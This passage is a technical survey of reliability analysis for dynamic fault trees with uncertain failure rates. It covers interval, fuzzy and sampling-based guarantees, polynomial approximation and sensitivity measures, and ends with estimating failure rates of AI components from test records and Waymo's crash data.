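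Duan, Lin and Hu (2017), in *Reliability Analysis for Complex Systems Based on Dynamic Evidential Network*, applied intervals and belief functions to a dynamic fault tree. The tree describes a braking system with 26 basic events and several cold spares. Most of the failure rates have intervals of about 20 per cent on either side of a central value. Duan and colleagues convert the tree into a network in which each component is working, failed or in an unknown state, and update it in steps of 500 hours. The results are:

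| Mission time (hours) | Lowest failure probability | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 1,500 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The figures for longer missions appear too low. One component, X2, wears out with age, and its published lifetime data imply at least a 4.3 per cent chance that it fails within 2,000 hours. In the results, the brakes fail if X2 or either of two other components fails. These three alone should bring the lowest failure probability to about 6 per cent, but the table gives 4.0. The published results match a calculation that reuses X2's low failure probability from the first 500 hours in every later step, as if X2 did not age. An interval for the rates does not account for an error like this in the model.

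### Fuzzy numbers

Fuzzy numbers represent vague judgments such as "the failure rate is low". Each value has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, where 1 means the value fits the description fully. The values above a chosen degree form an interval, which gets narrower as the degree increases. The program can compute bounds on the unreliability for each interval, and these bounds are also nested.

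This shows how quickly uncertainty in the result shrinks as uncertainty in the inputs shrinks. In the structural example of Li and colleagues, the failure probability ranges from about 0.005 to 2.7 per cent at the lowest degree of membership and narrows to 0.27 per cent at the highest. They conclude that collecting more data would be worthwhile in this case. If the upper bound had hardly moved, more data would have done little to improve the worst case.

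In *Uncertainty-Aware Dynamic Reliability Analysis Framework for Complex Systems* (2018), Kabir, Yazdi and colleagues used fuzzy numbers for a dynamic fault tree of a cardiac assist system, which has a spare processor, two motors and three pumps. Four experts rated the likelihood of each component's failure in words. Kabir and colleagues converted the words into fuzzy numbers and combined them with weights that depended partly on each expert's job, experience, education and age.

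They then reduced each fuzzy number to a single value before solving the model. For a switch in the system, the combined rating ran from 0.303 to 0.580 on a scale from 0 to 1. They converted its centre, 0.437, to a failure rate of 3.15 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Applying the same formula to the two ends of the rating gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, which differ by more than a factor of nine. The final result is a single unreliability for each mission time, so the method helps to fill in missing rates but doesn't show how uncertain the answer is. *Monte Carlo simulation to solve fuzzy dynamic fault tree* instead uses simulation to estimate fuzzy results for the dynamic gates.

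Fuzzy numbers are easy for experts to provide, but someone still has to decide exactly which numbers count as "low". Duan and colleagues say that choosing suitable membership functions in advance is extremely difficult, although they use fuzzy sets to obtain most of their own intervals. A membership function can be as hard to justify as a lognormal distribution.

Li and colleagues note that interval and fuzzy models have no built-in method for incorporating new data, whereas an analyst using a probability distribution can update it with Bayes' theorem after each test or failure. They recommend switching to probability distributions once there is enough information to support them. Until then, the upper bound may be enough to check an existing structure, but they warn that designing a new one around that bound alone can be overly conservative.

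## What does a finite sample of rates guarantee?

An analyst who draws 100 valuations and solves the Markov chain for each gets 100 values for the unreliability, but infinitely many valuations remain untried. Scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering, turns such a sample into a guarantee about the next draw. The guarantee has two percentages, the share of the distribution it covers and the confidence that it covers that much.

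### The highest of 100 draws

Suppose the analyst needs the unreliability at a single mission time and takes the highest of the 100 values as an upper limit. A new draw of the rates could still give a higher value. The probability that all 100 values fall in the lowest 95.5 per cent of the distribution is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent or so of samples, at least one value lies above that range, so the chance that a new draw exceeds the limit is at most 4.5 per cent.

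Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues prove the general rule in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021). With confidence β, the highest of *N* draws covers at least (1 − β)^(1/*N*) of the distribution. The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. At 99 per cent confidence, if many analysts each drew 100 valuations, at most 1 per cent of them would get a limit that covers less than 95.5 per cent of the distribution, and those analysts would have no way of knowing it.

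The formula does not include the number of states or the number of parameters. One of the paper's examples is a delivery drone with 900 uncertain parameters, most of them about wind and weather. From 5,000 draws, the paper concludes with 99.99 per cent confidence that on at least 90.6 per cent of days the drone can reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The analysis took under ten minutes. Exact region verification, by contrast, slows down sharply with each extra parameter.

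The paper has a second theorem for targets fixed in advance. If 20 of 100 draws miss the target, then with 99 per cent confidence at least 62.2 per cent of the distribution meets it. This bound is more cautious than necessary. Each draw either passes or fails, so the textbook binomial bound also applies, and it gives about 69 per cent.

### A band around the whole failure curve

A system may have to meet targets at several deadlines. The 2022 method of Badings and colleagues covers them all together:

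1. Draw *n* valuations independently from the distribution.
2. Solve the chain for each valuation at a series of deadlines. The results form a failure curve, which shows how the unreliability rises over time.
3. Fit a band around the curves by convex optimisation. The program chooses a lower and an upper limit at each deadline to minimise the band's total width plus a penalty for curves that stick out. The penalty is a constant ρ times the distance by which they do so.
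4. Count the curves that determine the band. These are all the curves that stick out, plus the smallest set of curves on its border that would hold it in place if the others were removed.
5. Use this count, the number of draws and the chosen confidence level to compute a lower bound on the probability that a new curve lies entirely inside the band.

The constant ρ controls how tight the band is. Moving the upper limit below the highest value narrows the band but adds a penalty of ρ times that reduction in width, so the band contains every curve if ρ is above 1. If ρ is between ½ and 1, the highest and lowest values at each deadline fall outside the band. If ρ is below ½, the second highest and second lowest values also fall outside.

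The guarantee depends on how many curves determine the band, because the remaining curves act as tests that the band has passed. In one example with 25 valuations and two measures, only four results determine the band. The other 21 guarantee, at 90 per cent confidence, that the band contains a new result with probability at least 61.5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent confidence, this probability bound drops to 45.5 per cent. Finding the smallest set of border curves can be slow, so the program removes them one at a time and checks whether the band changes. This may give too high a count, in which case the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

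The theorem guarantees that if all draws are independent and come from the same distribution, then in at least a fraction β of all samples of size *n*, the true probability that a new curve lies inside the band is at least the computed bound. The distribution can have any shape, and the analyst must be able to draw from it but doesn't need a formula for it.

The paper's main example is an epidemic with uncertain infection and recovery rates, where each curve shows the probability that the disease has died out by a given time. With 100 curves and 99 per cent confidence, a wide band contains a new curve with probability at least 79.4 per cent, and a narrow band does so with probability at least 7.5 per cent.

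These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities can be much higher. For a fault tree of a railway crossing, Badings and colleagues fitted bands that contained every sampled curve, then drew 1,000 new valuations to see how many of their curves fell inside. The table shows averages over ten repetitions:

| Curves in the sample | Guaranteed, 90% confidence | Guaranteed, 99.9% confidence | New curves inside the band |
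|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.5% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| 800 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99.5% |

Treating each deadline separately gives a far weaker guarantee, because the individual probabilities have to be multiplied. Even 88 per cent at each of 25 deadlines gives only about 4 per cent overall. Each guarantee also needs a higher confidence level so that all 25 hold at once. In practice the deadlines are closely related, because a valuation that gives a high unreliability at one deadline usually does so at the next.

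For a fault tree with 25 deadlines and 100 draws, the joint method gives a much higher percentage than separate treatment, though the paper's text and detailed results disagree on the confidence levels. The text gives 84.8 per cent for the joint method and 4.5 per cent for separate treatment, both at 99 per cent confidence. The detailed results give 90.8 and 4.5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and 84.8 and 1.0 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence.

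### Fault trees with more than 20 unknown rates

The symbolic method of 2016 reached its limit at about three unknown rates. Sampling handled fault trees with 21 to 29:

| Fault tree | Parameters | Solving 100 valuations | Fitting the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing, smaller version | 21 | 2.4 seconds | 29 seconds |
| HECS, larger version | 24 | 194 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Railway crossing, larger version | 29 | 28 seconds | 25 seconds |

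These times depend on approximate solving. The program builds only the states that the chain is reasonably likely to reach. It then computes the unreliability twice, once treating all the missing states as safe and once treating them all as failures. The true value lies between these bounds, and the program adds states until the two results differ by less than 1 per cent. Solving the larger HECS tree exactly takes 15 minutes for a single valuation, or about 25 hours for 100. For a model of an epidemic among 140 people, approximate solving cut the time for 100 valuations from 49 minutes to 9.

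Approximation can weaken the guarantee because it makes each result an interval. The band must enclose whole intervals, and the count must include every curve that might touch the border. For the larger railway crossing, 100 rough solutions initially gave a guarantee of 2.1 per cent. Solving 31 of them more precisely raised it to 74.7 per cent.

### A polynomial in place of the exact formula

A band shows how much the unreliability varies but not how it depends on each rate. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (Liu, Turrini and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample to fit a simple polynomial that approximates the solution function. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with open choices. "PAC" means "probably approximately correct".

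The analyst first chooses the polynomial's degree. The program draws valuations, solves the model for each and uses linear programming to find the coefficients that make the largest error in the sample as small as possible. This largest error is the margin. With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is within the margin of the true value for all but a fraction ε of the distribution, provided that

number of draws ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + *k* + 1),

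where *k* is the number of coefficients. The program needs only the value at each draw, so the true function can contain exponentials. The method could therefore provide an approximate formula for unreliability by a fixed deadline, which the exact symbolic methods can't handle.

With ε and η both at 5 per cent and two parameters, a linear fit needs 280 draws and a quadratic one 400. However, the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of parameters. For the 21 rates of the smaller railway crossing, a quadratic would need 10,280 draws and a polynomial of degree five about 2.6 million.

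Chi and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that tries to recover from a failed request. Its probability of success depends on two uncertain probabilities, *p* and *q*, and ranges from 0.04 to 0.86. Two linear fits to separate random samples had margins of 0.090 and 0.098, and two quadratic fits had margins of 0.034 and 0.038.

The margin does not hold everywhere. At the corner where *p* and *q* are both 0.2, the first linear fit gives a probability of −0.09. The true value is 0.04, so the error of 0.13 exceeds the margin of 0.09. This is consistent with the theorem because such corners make up only a small part of the distribution.

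Liu and colleagues tested how often their program could produce a polynomial within ten minutes. On 936 questions about probabilities, it found a quadratic for 585, while Storm found the exact formula for 576 and PRISM for 522. Running eight copies of the solver in parallel raised its total to 621. The program's advantage was larger on 620 questions about expected values, where it succeeded on 302, Storm on 224 and PRISM on 153.

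The 2026 paper has a larger evaluation, with 2,997 benchmarks, but it addresses a different question. It compares two ways of finding the highest or lowest value in a region, using only discrete-time models. One uses a polynomial of degree zero, which is a constant set by the most extreme value among the random draws. The other is DIRECT, an existing algorithm that repeatedly divides the region into boxes and concentrates on the most promising ones. Random draws produced an answer for 1,979 benchmarks, and the best version of DIRECT for 1,516. Random draws and standard DIRECT both completed 1,339 benchmarks. DIRECT found the more extreme value on 1,127 of these, and random draws on 59.

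The differences were usually small, averaging 0.0046 for probabilities. Still, the highest value in a random sample is usually a little below the true maximum. Chi and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to a valuation drawn at random, not to one chosen because it is the worst.

### Rare events and wide distributions

Rare failures are not in themselves a problem when the program solves the chain instead of simulating it. The difficulty lies in rare *valuations*. Suppose that one valuation in 10,000 is disastrous. A sample of 100 then has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. The rule for the highest draw gives the number needed at 99 per cent confidence:

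| Share of the distribution left uncovered | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |

At the speeds reported above, 46,050 draws would take about 18 minutes for the smaller railway crossing and 25 hours for the larger HECS tree. This is feasible, but the answer would depend on the most extreme part of the chosen distribution, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

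A guarantee that covers 95 per cent of draws could also leave out most of what determines the mean risk. As the previous section showed, the highest 5 per cent of values can supply most of a rate's mean when the error factor is large.

Every guarantee in this section holds only for the distribution the analyst chose. Suppose a rate lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ per hour, and the analyst draws it uniformly, which is the default in both polynomial papers. Only 4.9 per cent of draws fall below 5 × 10⁻⁵. With ε at 5 per cent, the polynomial could therefore miss its margin at every rate below that point without violating the guarantee. Those rates make up more than half of the range on a logarithmic scale.

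The published tests provide little evidence about such wide ranges. Badings and colleagues state the distributions for two of their models. In the epidemic model, both rates have standard deviations of at most 5 per cent of the mean, and in a model of a data buffer, no parameter varies by more than a factor of three. The theorem still holds for a wider distribution, but the band is less useful. In the monitor example from the previous section, where the monitor's rate has an error factor of 10, a typical band from 100 draws would run from about 0.1 to 40 per cent unreliability at 1,000 hours.

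The polynomial is also less useful for rare events, because its margin is an absolute error. If the true unreliability is around one in a million, a margin of 0.01 is useless, since a formula that always returned zero would meet it. Chi and colleagues offer the option of replacing the exact solver with simulation when a model is too large to solve. This makes the problem worse, because measuring rare failures accurately takes many simulated histories.

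### Would logarithms help?

The reasoning and calculations here are the author's own. Taking logarithms makes no difference to the band, because the optimal limits at each deadline depend only on the order of the values, which logarithms preserve.

Logarithms help a great deal when fitting the polynomial. The program can fit a polynomial in the logarithms of the rates to the logarithm of the unreliability, and it remains a linear program because the coefficients still enter linearly. The sample-size formula also stays the same. The margin becomes a factor instead of an absolute error, so the fit needs about the same relative accuracy for an unreliability of one in a billion as for one in ten.

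A logarithmic scale suits fault trees well when failures are rare. In the monitor example, the unreliability is then close to *amt*²/2, so its logarithm is nearly linear in the logarithms of *a* and *m*. If both rates lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour and the mission lasts 1,000 hours, this formula is accurate to about 1 per cent throughout the region. The best linear fit on the ordinary scale has a margin of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 2,000 times the lowest unreliability in the region. A quadratic does much better here because it can include the product *am*, but a system that fails only after four components have failed would need a polynomial of degree four.

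A harder test is the monitor example with *m* = 0.0001 and *a* between 0.00001 and 0.1 per hour, where the unreliability rises to 2.9 per cent and then falls. With *x* = (log₁₀ *a* + 3)/2, the quadratic

log₁₀(unreliability) ≈ −1.68 + 0.2*x* − 1.6*x*²

is within a factor of 1.5 of the true value across all four orders of magnitude. The analyst must still apply that factor before comparing the result with a target. On its own, the quadratic peaks at 2.1 per cent and would wrongly pass a limit of 2.5 per cent.

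Taking logarithms does not make up for missing draws, so a fit to 400 valuations can still be wrong by any factor in the part of the distribution that the guarantee does not cover. Drawing the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale would at least give each order of magnitude the same number of draws, but the guarantee would then apply to that distribution, even if it does not match the analyst's beliefs about the rates.

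## Which unknown rate matters most?

An engineer who can improve or test only one component can choose it by calculating how strongly the result responds to each rate. In a dynamic fault tree, this response can change sign within the range of uncertainty. The engineer may also already know the most influential rate well, in which case further testing would achieve little.

### Derivatives and elasticities

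The derivative with respect to a rate measures how fast the result changes when we change that rate slightly and keep the others fixed. Derivatives are hard to compare when the rates differ in size. In the monitor example with *a* = 0.00001 and *m* = 0.0001 per hour, the derivative with respect to *a* is ten times the derivative with respect to *m*. But an increase of 0.00001 doubles *a* and raises *m* by only 10 per cent.

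The elasticity corrects for this. It is the percentage change in the result for a 1 per cent change in the rate:

elasticity = derivative × rate / result.

It is also the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. For the monitor example with *m* = 0.0001 per hour and a mission time of 1,000 hours, the elasticities of the unreliability are:

| Failure rate of A (per hour) | Elasticity in *a* | Elasticity in *m* |
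|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +0.99 | +0.97 |
| 0.0001 | +0.93 | +0.97 |
| 0.0018 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

The unreliability is nearly proportional to *m* in every row, so a better monitor always helps. The effect of making component A more reliable depends on the value of *a*. At *a* = 0.00001, *a* ranks slightly above *m*, and a more reliable A makes the system safer. At 0.0018, small changes in *a* have no effect. At 0.01, a more reliable A makes a dangerous failure more likely. If the analyst knows only that *a* lies in this range, a ranking calculated at one value could be badly wrong.

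The ranking also depends on the measure. Haverkort and Meeuwissen (1995), in *Sensitivity & Uncertainty Analysis of Markov-Reward Models*, studied SIFT, a flight-control computer with several processors and buses. Coverage is the probability that the computer isolates a failed part instead of crashing. Higher coverage of bus failures increased the computer's availability but lowered its average performance, because it keeps running with fewer buses after an isolated failure, while the manual restart after a crash restores all of them.

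### Importance measures

Importance measures rank basic events instead of rates. A common one is the Birnbaum index, which is the probability that the system fails by the mission time given that the component has failed by then, minus the probability given that it has not.

In a static tree with independent components, this index is also a derivative. If *q* is the probability that the component has failed, then

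unreliability = *q* × P(system fails | component failed) + (1 − *q*) × P(system fails | component working).

The derivative with respect to *q* is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which is the Birnbaum index. To get the derivative with respect to the failure rate λ, we multiply the index by d*q*/dλ = *t*e^(−λ*t*). Storm can compute the index for static trees, as Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) describe in *BDDs Strike Back*.

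This link doesn't hold for order-dependent gates, because a higher failure rate changes when a component fails as well as whether it fails. In the monitor example with *a* = 0.01, the Birnbaum index of A is +0.0099, since the system can't fail dangerously unless A has failed, but the elasticity in *a* is −0.99, so raising *a* makes a dangerous failure less likely.

The two importance measures that Volk and colleagues compute from the Markov chain don't identify the most important rate either. The Fussell-Vesely measure is 1 for both A and M, because both have always failed when the system fails, so it doesn't rank them. The criticality measure is 1 for A and 0 for M, because A always fails last and so causes the system to fail. At *a* = 0.0018, criticality therefore ranks A first, although a small change in A's rate has no effect on the unreliability and a 1 per cent change in *m* changes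 it by almost 1 per cent. Criticality is useful for diagnosing a failure that has happened, but derivatives are better for deciding which rate to reduce.

Ruijters and Stoelinga describe importance measures for cut sequences as "not well developed". Cut sequences are the ordered lists of failures that cause a dynamic tree to fail. More recently, *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance* (Andrews and Lunt, 2024) extended the standard measures to fault trees whose basic events depend on each other.

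Splitting a large tree into modules, which are independent subtrees, helps with the analysis. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives Birnbaum's rule that a component's importance to the system is its importance to its module times the module's importance to the system. Derivatives multiply in the same way. Suppose the monitor and component A form a module in a larger system, which also fails if a power supply fails. If the power supply has a 5 per cent chance of failing by the mission time, the system's derivative with respect to *m* is 0.95 times the module's. The analyst needs a Markov chain only for the module.

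This shortcut works when every gate above the module is static. If the module feeds a PAND, its failure probability at the mission time is not enough, because the PAND's output also depends on when the module fails. Sher, Stoelinga and Volk (2024), in *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees*, found that analysing modules separately can prevent the number of states from exploding.

### Derivatives from equations

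An analyst who has a formula for the result can differentiate it. Without a formula, the simplest method is to change one rate slightly and solve the chain again. A more exact method is to differentiate the chain's equations.

The motorbike from the first section shows how. Let *T*₀ be the mean time to failure from the start, *T*₁ the mean time remaining once the spare is in use, and *T*₂ the mean time remaining if the stored spare fails first. With failure rates *w* for each mounted wheel, *r* for the spare in use and *r*/10 for the spare in storage, the equations are:

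- (2*w* + *r*/10) · *T*₀ = 1 + 2*w* · *T*₁ + (*r*/10) · *T*₂
- (*w* + *r*) · *T*₁ = 1
- 2*w* · *T*₂ = 1

Differentiating both sides with respect to *w*, and writing *T*′ for the derivative of *T*, gives:

- (2*w* + *r*/10) · *T*₀′ = 2*w* · *T*₁′ + (*r*/10) · *T*₂′ + 2(*T*₁ − *T*₀)
- (*w* + *r*) · *T*₁′ = −*T*₁
- 2*w* · *T*₂′ = −2*T*₂

The unknowns have the same coefficients as before, and only the constants differ. With *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the first system gives *T*₀ = 1.606 and the second gives *T*₀′ = −2.294. The elasticity in *w* is therefore −0.71. The same calculation for *r* gives −0.29, so the mounted wheels matter about two and a half times as much as the spare. The two elasticities add up to −1, as they should, because doubling every rate must halve the mean time to failure.

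In general, if **x** contains the value for every state, **P** the jump probabilities and **r** the average time spent in each state, then **x** = **Px** + **r**. Differentiating gives

(**I** − **P**) **x**′ = **P**′**x** + **r**′,

where **I** is the identity matrix. This takes one extra linear system for each parameter.

Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, tested this approach on models with up to 1.28 million states. They also extended it to robust chains, in which each probability can lie anywhere in an interval and the program computes the worst case. Because solving a separate system for every parameter is slow, they designed a linear program that finds the parameters with the highest derivatives directly. These are some of their results for a vehicle crossing a grid of slippery terrain:

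| Chain | States | Parameters | Solving the chain | Highest derivative | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 9,831 | 26 seconds | 6 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Ordinary | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 10 hours |
| Robust | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.7 minutes | 3.5 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

The times in the last column are extrapolated from ten parameters. The program exceeded the one-hour limit before reaching the derivatives for an ordinary chain with 1.28 million states and 10,000 parameters, and for a robust chain with 80,000 states.

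There is also a way to get every derivative from a single extra system. For the motorbike, we can write *T*₀′ as a sum over the three states:

0.909 × 2(*T*₁ − *T*₀) + 0.606 × (−*T*₁) + 0.091 × (−2*T*₂) = −2.294.

The numbers 0.909, 0.606 and 0.091 are the average times the bike spends in each state. The other factors show how a higher *w* affects the remaining lifetime from each state. The average times don't depend on which rate we differentiate by, so the program needs to compute them only once. Each further derivative is then a sum over the states. This could greatly reduce the times in the last column for ordinary chains.

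For unreliability by a deadline, the same approach adds a differential equation for every state. Fault trees without repair can be analyzed another way because their chains have no loops. *Transient analysis of acyclic markov chains* (Maire, Reibman and Trivedi, 1987) shows how to derive formulas for such chains with time as a symbol, along with their derivatives with respect to the parameters. Ou and Dugan (2003), in *Approximate sensitivity analysis for acyclic Markov reliability models*, thought exact sensitivity analysis could require too much computation, so they developed an approximation for chains without loops that requires less. They presented it on the chain of a dynamic fault tree and reported that it performed quite well in test cases.

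### Derivatives from sampled paths

For chains too large to store, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate derivatives by simulating paths. They divide the derivative of each jump's probability by the probability itself, add up these ratios along the path, and multiply the sum by the path's reward, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these products over many paths approaches the true derivative.

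In the monitor example with *m* = 1 and *a* = 2, the jump to *unwatched* has probability *m*/(*m* + *a*) = 1/3, and the derivative of this probability with respect to *m* is 2/9. Dividing the derivative by the probability gives 2/3. One third of the paths end in a dangerous failure and count 2/3 each, while the others count zero, so the average is 2/9, which equals the derivative.

Gall and colleagues tested the sampling method on randomly generated discrete-time chains with 100 parameters. At about 260,000 states, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds. Sampling time grew much more slowly because it depends on the length of the paths rather than the number of states. With a million paths, the error in the gradient was about 1.3 per cent of the gradient's norm. In another test, they gave each method 100 seconds to improve the parameters of chains with 5,000 states. Sampling made far more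 progress than exact solvers because it took many more steps, and even 10 or 100 paths per step gave fast early gains.

These chains are not fault trees. Rare failures would also be harder to handle, because only paths that end in failure contribute to the estimate. An earlier paper, *Likelihood ratio sensitivity analysis for Markovian models of highly dependable systems*, found that derivative estimates of this kind were not much noisier than estimates of the reliability measures, so techniques for simulating rare failures could also help estimate derivatives.

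### Sharing out the uncertainty

Derivatives don't account for how uncertain each rate is. Haverkort and Meeuwissen include this uncertainty by multiplying the square of each derivative by the variance of that rate. If the rates are independent, the sum of these products approximates the variance of the result. The approximation is good only if the result is nearly linear in the rates over their range of uncertainty.

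Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, avoid this assumption. A rate's first-order index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the rate's true value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned all the other rates. The total index is higher than the first-order index if the rate interacts with others, meaning its effect depends on their values.

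The scale matters a great deal. Suppose failures are rare, so that the unreliability in the monitor example is about *amt*²/2, and *a* and *m* have independent lognormal distributions with the same error factor. The two rates are then equally important. But if we compute the indices on the unreliability itself, most of the variance comes from interaction when the error factor is large:

| Error factor of each rate | First-order index of each rate | Interaction |
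|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 12% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

Judging by the table, learning either rate would seem almost useless at an error factor of 100, because nearly all the variance comes from the rare cases in which both rates are extremely high. Few samples contain such cases, so the indices are very hard to estimate. Taking the logarithm of the unreliability turns the product into a sum, and each rate then has an index of 50 per cent whatever the error factor.

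Taking the logarithm of the result shows which rate is responsible for its variation across orders of magnitude. However, it treats a rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million the same as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent. If the decision depends on the mean unreliability, the analyst should also check which rate causes the highest values.

In the full monitor example, suppose *a* is log-uniform between 0.00001 and 0.1, and *m* has a median of 0.0001 and an error factor of 10. On the logarithmic scale, *a* then accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance and *m* for almost all the rest. If we instead estimate the shares by multiplying squared elasticities by the variances of the logarithms, the share of *a* is 79 per cent with elasticities computed at *a* = 0.00001 and zero at *a* = 0.0018.

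The usual way to estimate all first-order and total indices from samples requires solving the chain *N*(*k* + 2) times, where *k* is the number of rates and *N* is typically at least 1,000. At the speeds reported in the previous section, this would take about 9 minutes for the railway crossing with 21 rates and 14 hours for the larger HECS tree with 24.

The standard indices also assume that the uncertain rates are independent. Identical components with one shared rate are easy to handle, since the shared rate counts as a single input. Several rates estimated by the same expert are harder to handle. Haverkort and Meeuwissen recommend treating such estimates as correlated, because an expert who overestimates one rate will tend to overestimate the others.

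### The rate most worth measuring

A rate can have a strong influence on the result and still not be worth measuring, because the analyst already knows it well. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain. On each type, the vehicle has an unknown probability of slipping, which the analyst estimates from trials. Two of the terrain types compare as follows:

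| Terrain | Trials so far | Change in estimated travel time per unit of slipping probability | Change in upper bound on travel time from one more trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 12 | 16.0 steps | −2.74 steps |
| Type 4 | 60 | 23.0 steps | −0.07 steps |

Type 4 affects travel time more than type 1 does, but another trial on type 1 would lower the upper bound about 40 times as much as another trial on type 4.

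They then used this second kind of derivative to choose where to sample next. They tested this strategy on a model with 800 states and 100 terrain types, and on a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. On both, it approached the true result faster than sampling all parameters equally or sampling the one with the widest interval. It also did better than a rule that combined the width of a parameter's interval with how often the vehicle would encounter that parameter.

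The experiments assume that the analyst can sample any parameter at will, but some failure rates take much longer to measure than others. A component with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour fails every 100 hours on average, while one with a rate of 0.00001 per hour fails every 100,000 hours. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total component-hours needed.

Measuring a rate is also only useful if the result could change the decision. Suppose we know that *m* is 0.0001, but *a* could be anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1. If the unreliability must be at most 5 per cent, measuring *a* is pointless, because the unreliability never exceeds 2.9 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the unreliability exceeds it when *a* is between about 0.00024 and 0.0099, so measuring *a* could affect whether we accept the design.

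Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much knowing *a* is worth. If every order of magnitude of *a* is equally likely, the design has a 40 per cent chance of missing the 1 per cent limit. Suppose that accepting a design that misses the limit costs 2 million euros, and rejecting one that meets it costs 1 million. Accepting the design then has an expected cost of 0.8 million and rejecting it 0.6 million, so without more data it is better to reject it. Someone who knew *a* exactly would avoid both mistakes, so knowing *a* is worth up to 0.6 million euros.

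A test can be useful without determining *a* precisely. If 13 copies of component A run for 1,000 hours each without a failure, *a* is below about 0.00023 per hour with 95 per cent confidence. That bound is just inside the acceptable range, though *a* could be far lower.

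## How well are the failure rates of AI components known?

To estimate a failure rate, we need a definition of failure, a count of failures and a measure of exposure (how much use the count covers). The test of 13 components at the end of the previous section had all three. A component either worked or didn't, none failed, and together they ran for 13,000 hours. For AI components, at least one of the three is usually missing or open to dispute.

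### From failures per task to failures per hour

Tests of AI systems mostly count failures per task, whereas a Markov chain needs a rate per hour. Suppose a component does *r* tasks an hour and fails each one independently with probability *p*. It gets through *t* hours without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^(*rt*). Setting this equal to e^(−λ*t*) gives

λ = −*r* · ln(1 − *p*),

which is close to *rp* when *p* is small. If an agent does ten tasks an hour and fails 0.8 per cent of them, its rate is 0.08 per hour. The same agent doing one task a day has a rate of about 0.0003 per hour, so the rate describes the workload as much as the agent.

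The formula gives the time to the *first* failure, and a fault tree without repair treats that failure as permanent. This suits a pump, but an agent that fails at one task may do the next one correctly. A rate makes sense if the first failure does lasting harm or leaves the component compromised. A probability per event is better for modelling whether a monitor will catch a particular event, and the probabilistic dependency described in the second section can represent it.

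### What a clean test record proves

If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, where the 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

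For a rate, the bound is 3 divided by the hours of operation. Showing that a component meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour from the first section, which applies to the most safety-critical car functions, would take 300 million hours without a failure. That is over three years of driving day and night for a fleet of 10,000 cars.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose 3 million trials consist of 1,000 different tasks, each repeated 3,000 times, and the agent either always or never fails a given task. The repeats then add no information, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published data in which agents attempt the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of these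 sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent.

### Waymo's crash record

The best-measured AI system here is a driverless taxi. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it publishes crash rates for several outcomes. The counts below follow from those rates and the mileage, the intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo also uses, and the last column assumes an average speed of 20 miles per hour:

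| Outcome | Crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Every row has the same exposure, so the precision of each rate depends on the number of crashes. The interval's upper bound is 1.3 times its lower bound with 182 crashes, and 14 times with three. Waymo also sets aside possible serious-injury crashes when it can't get the police report in time, and one or two more would change the serious-injury rate a lot.

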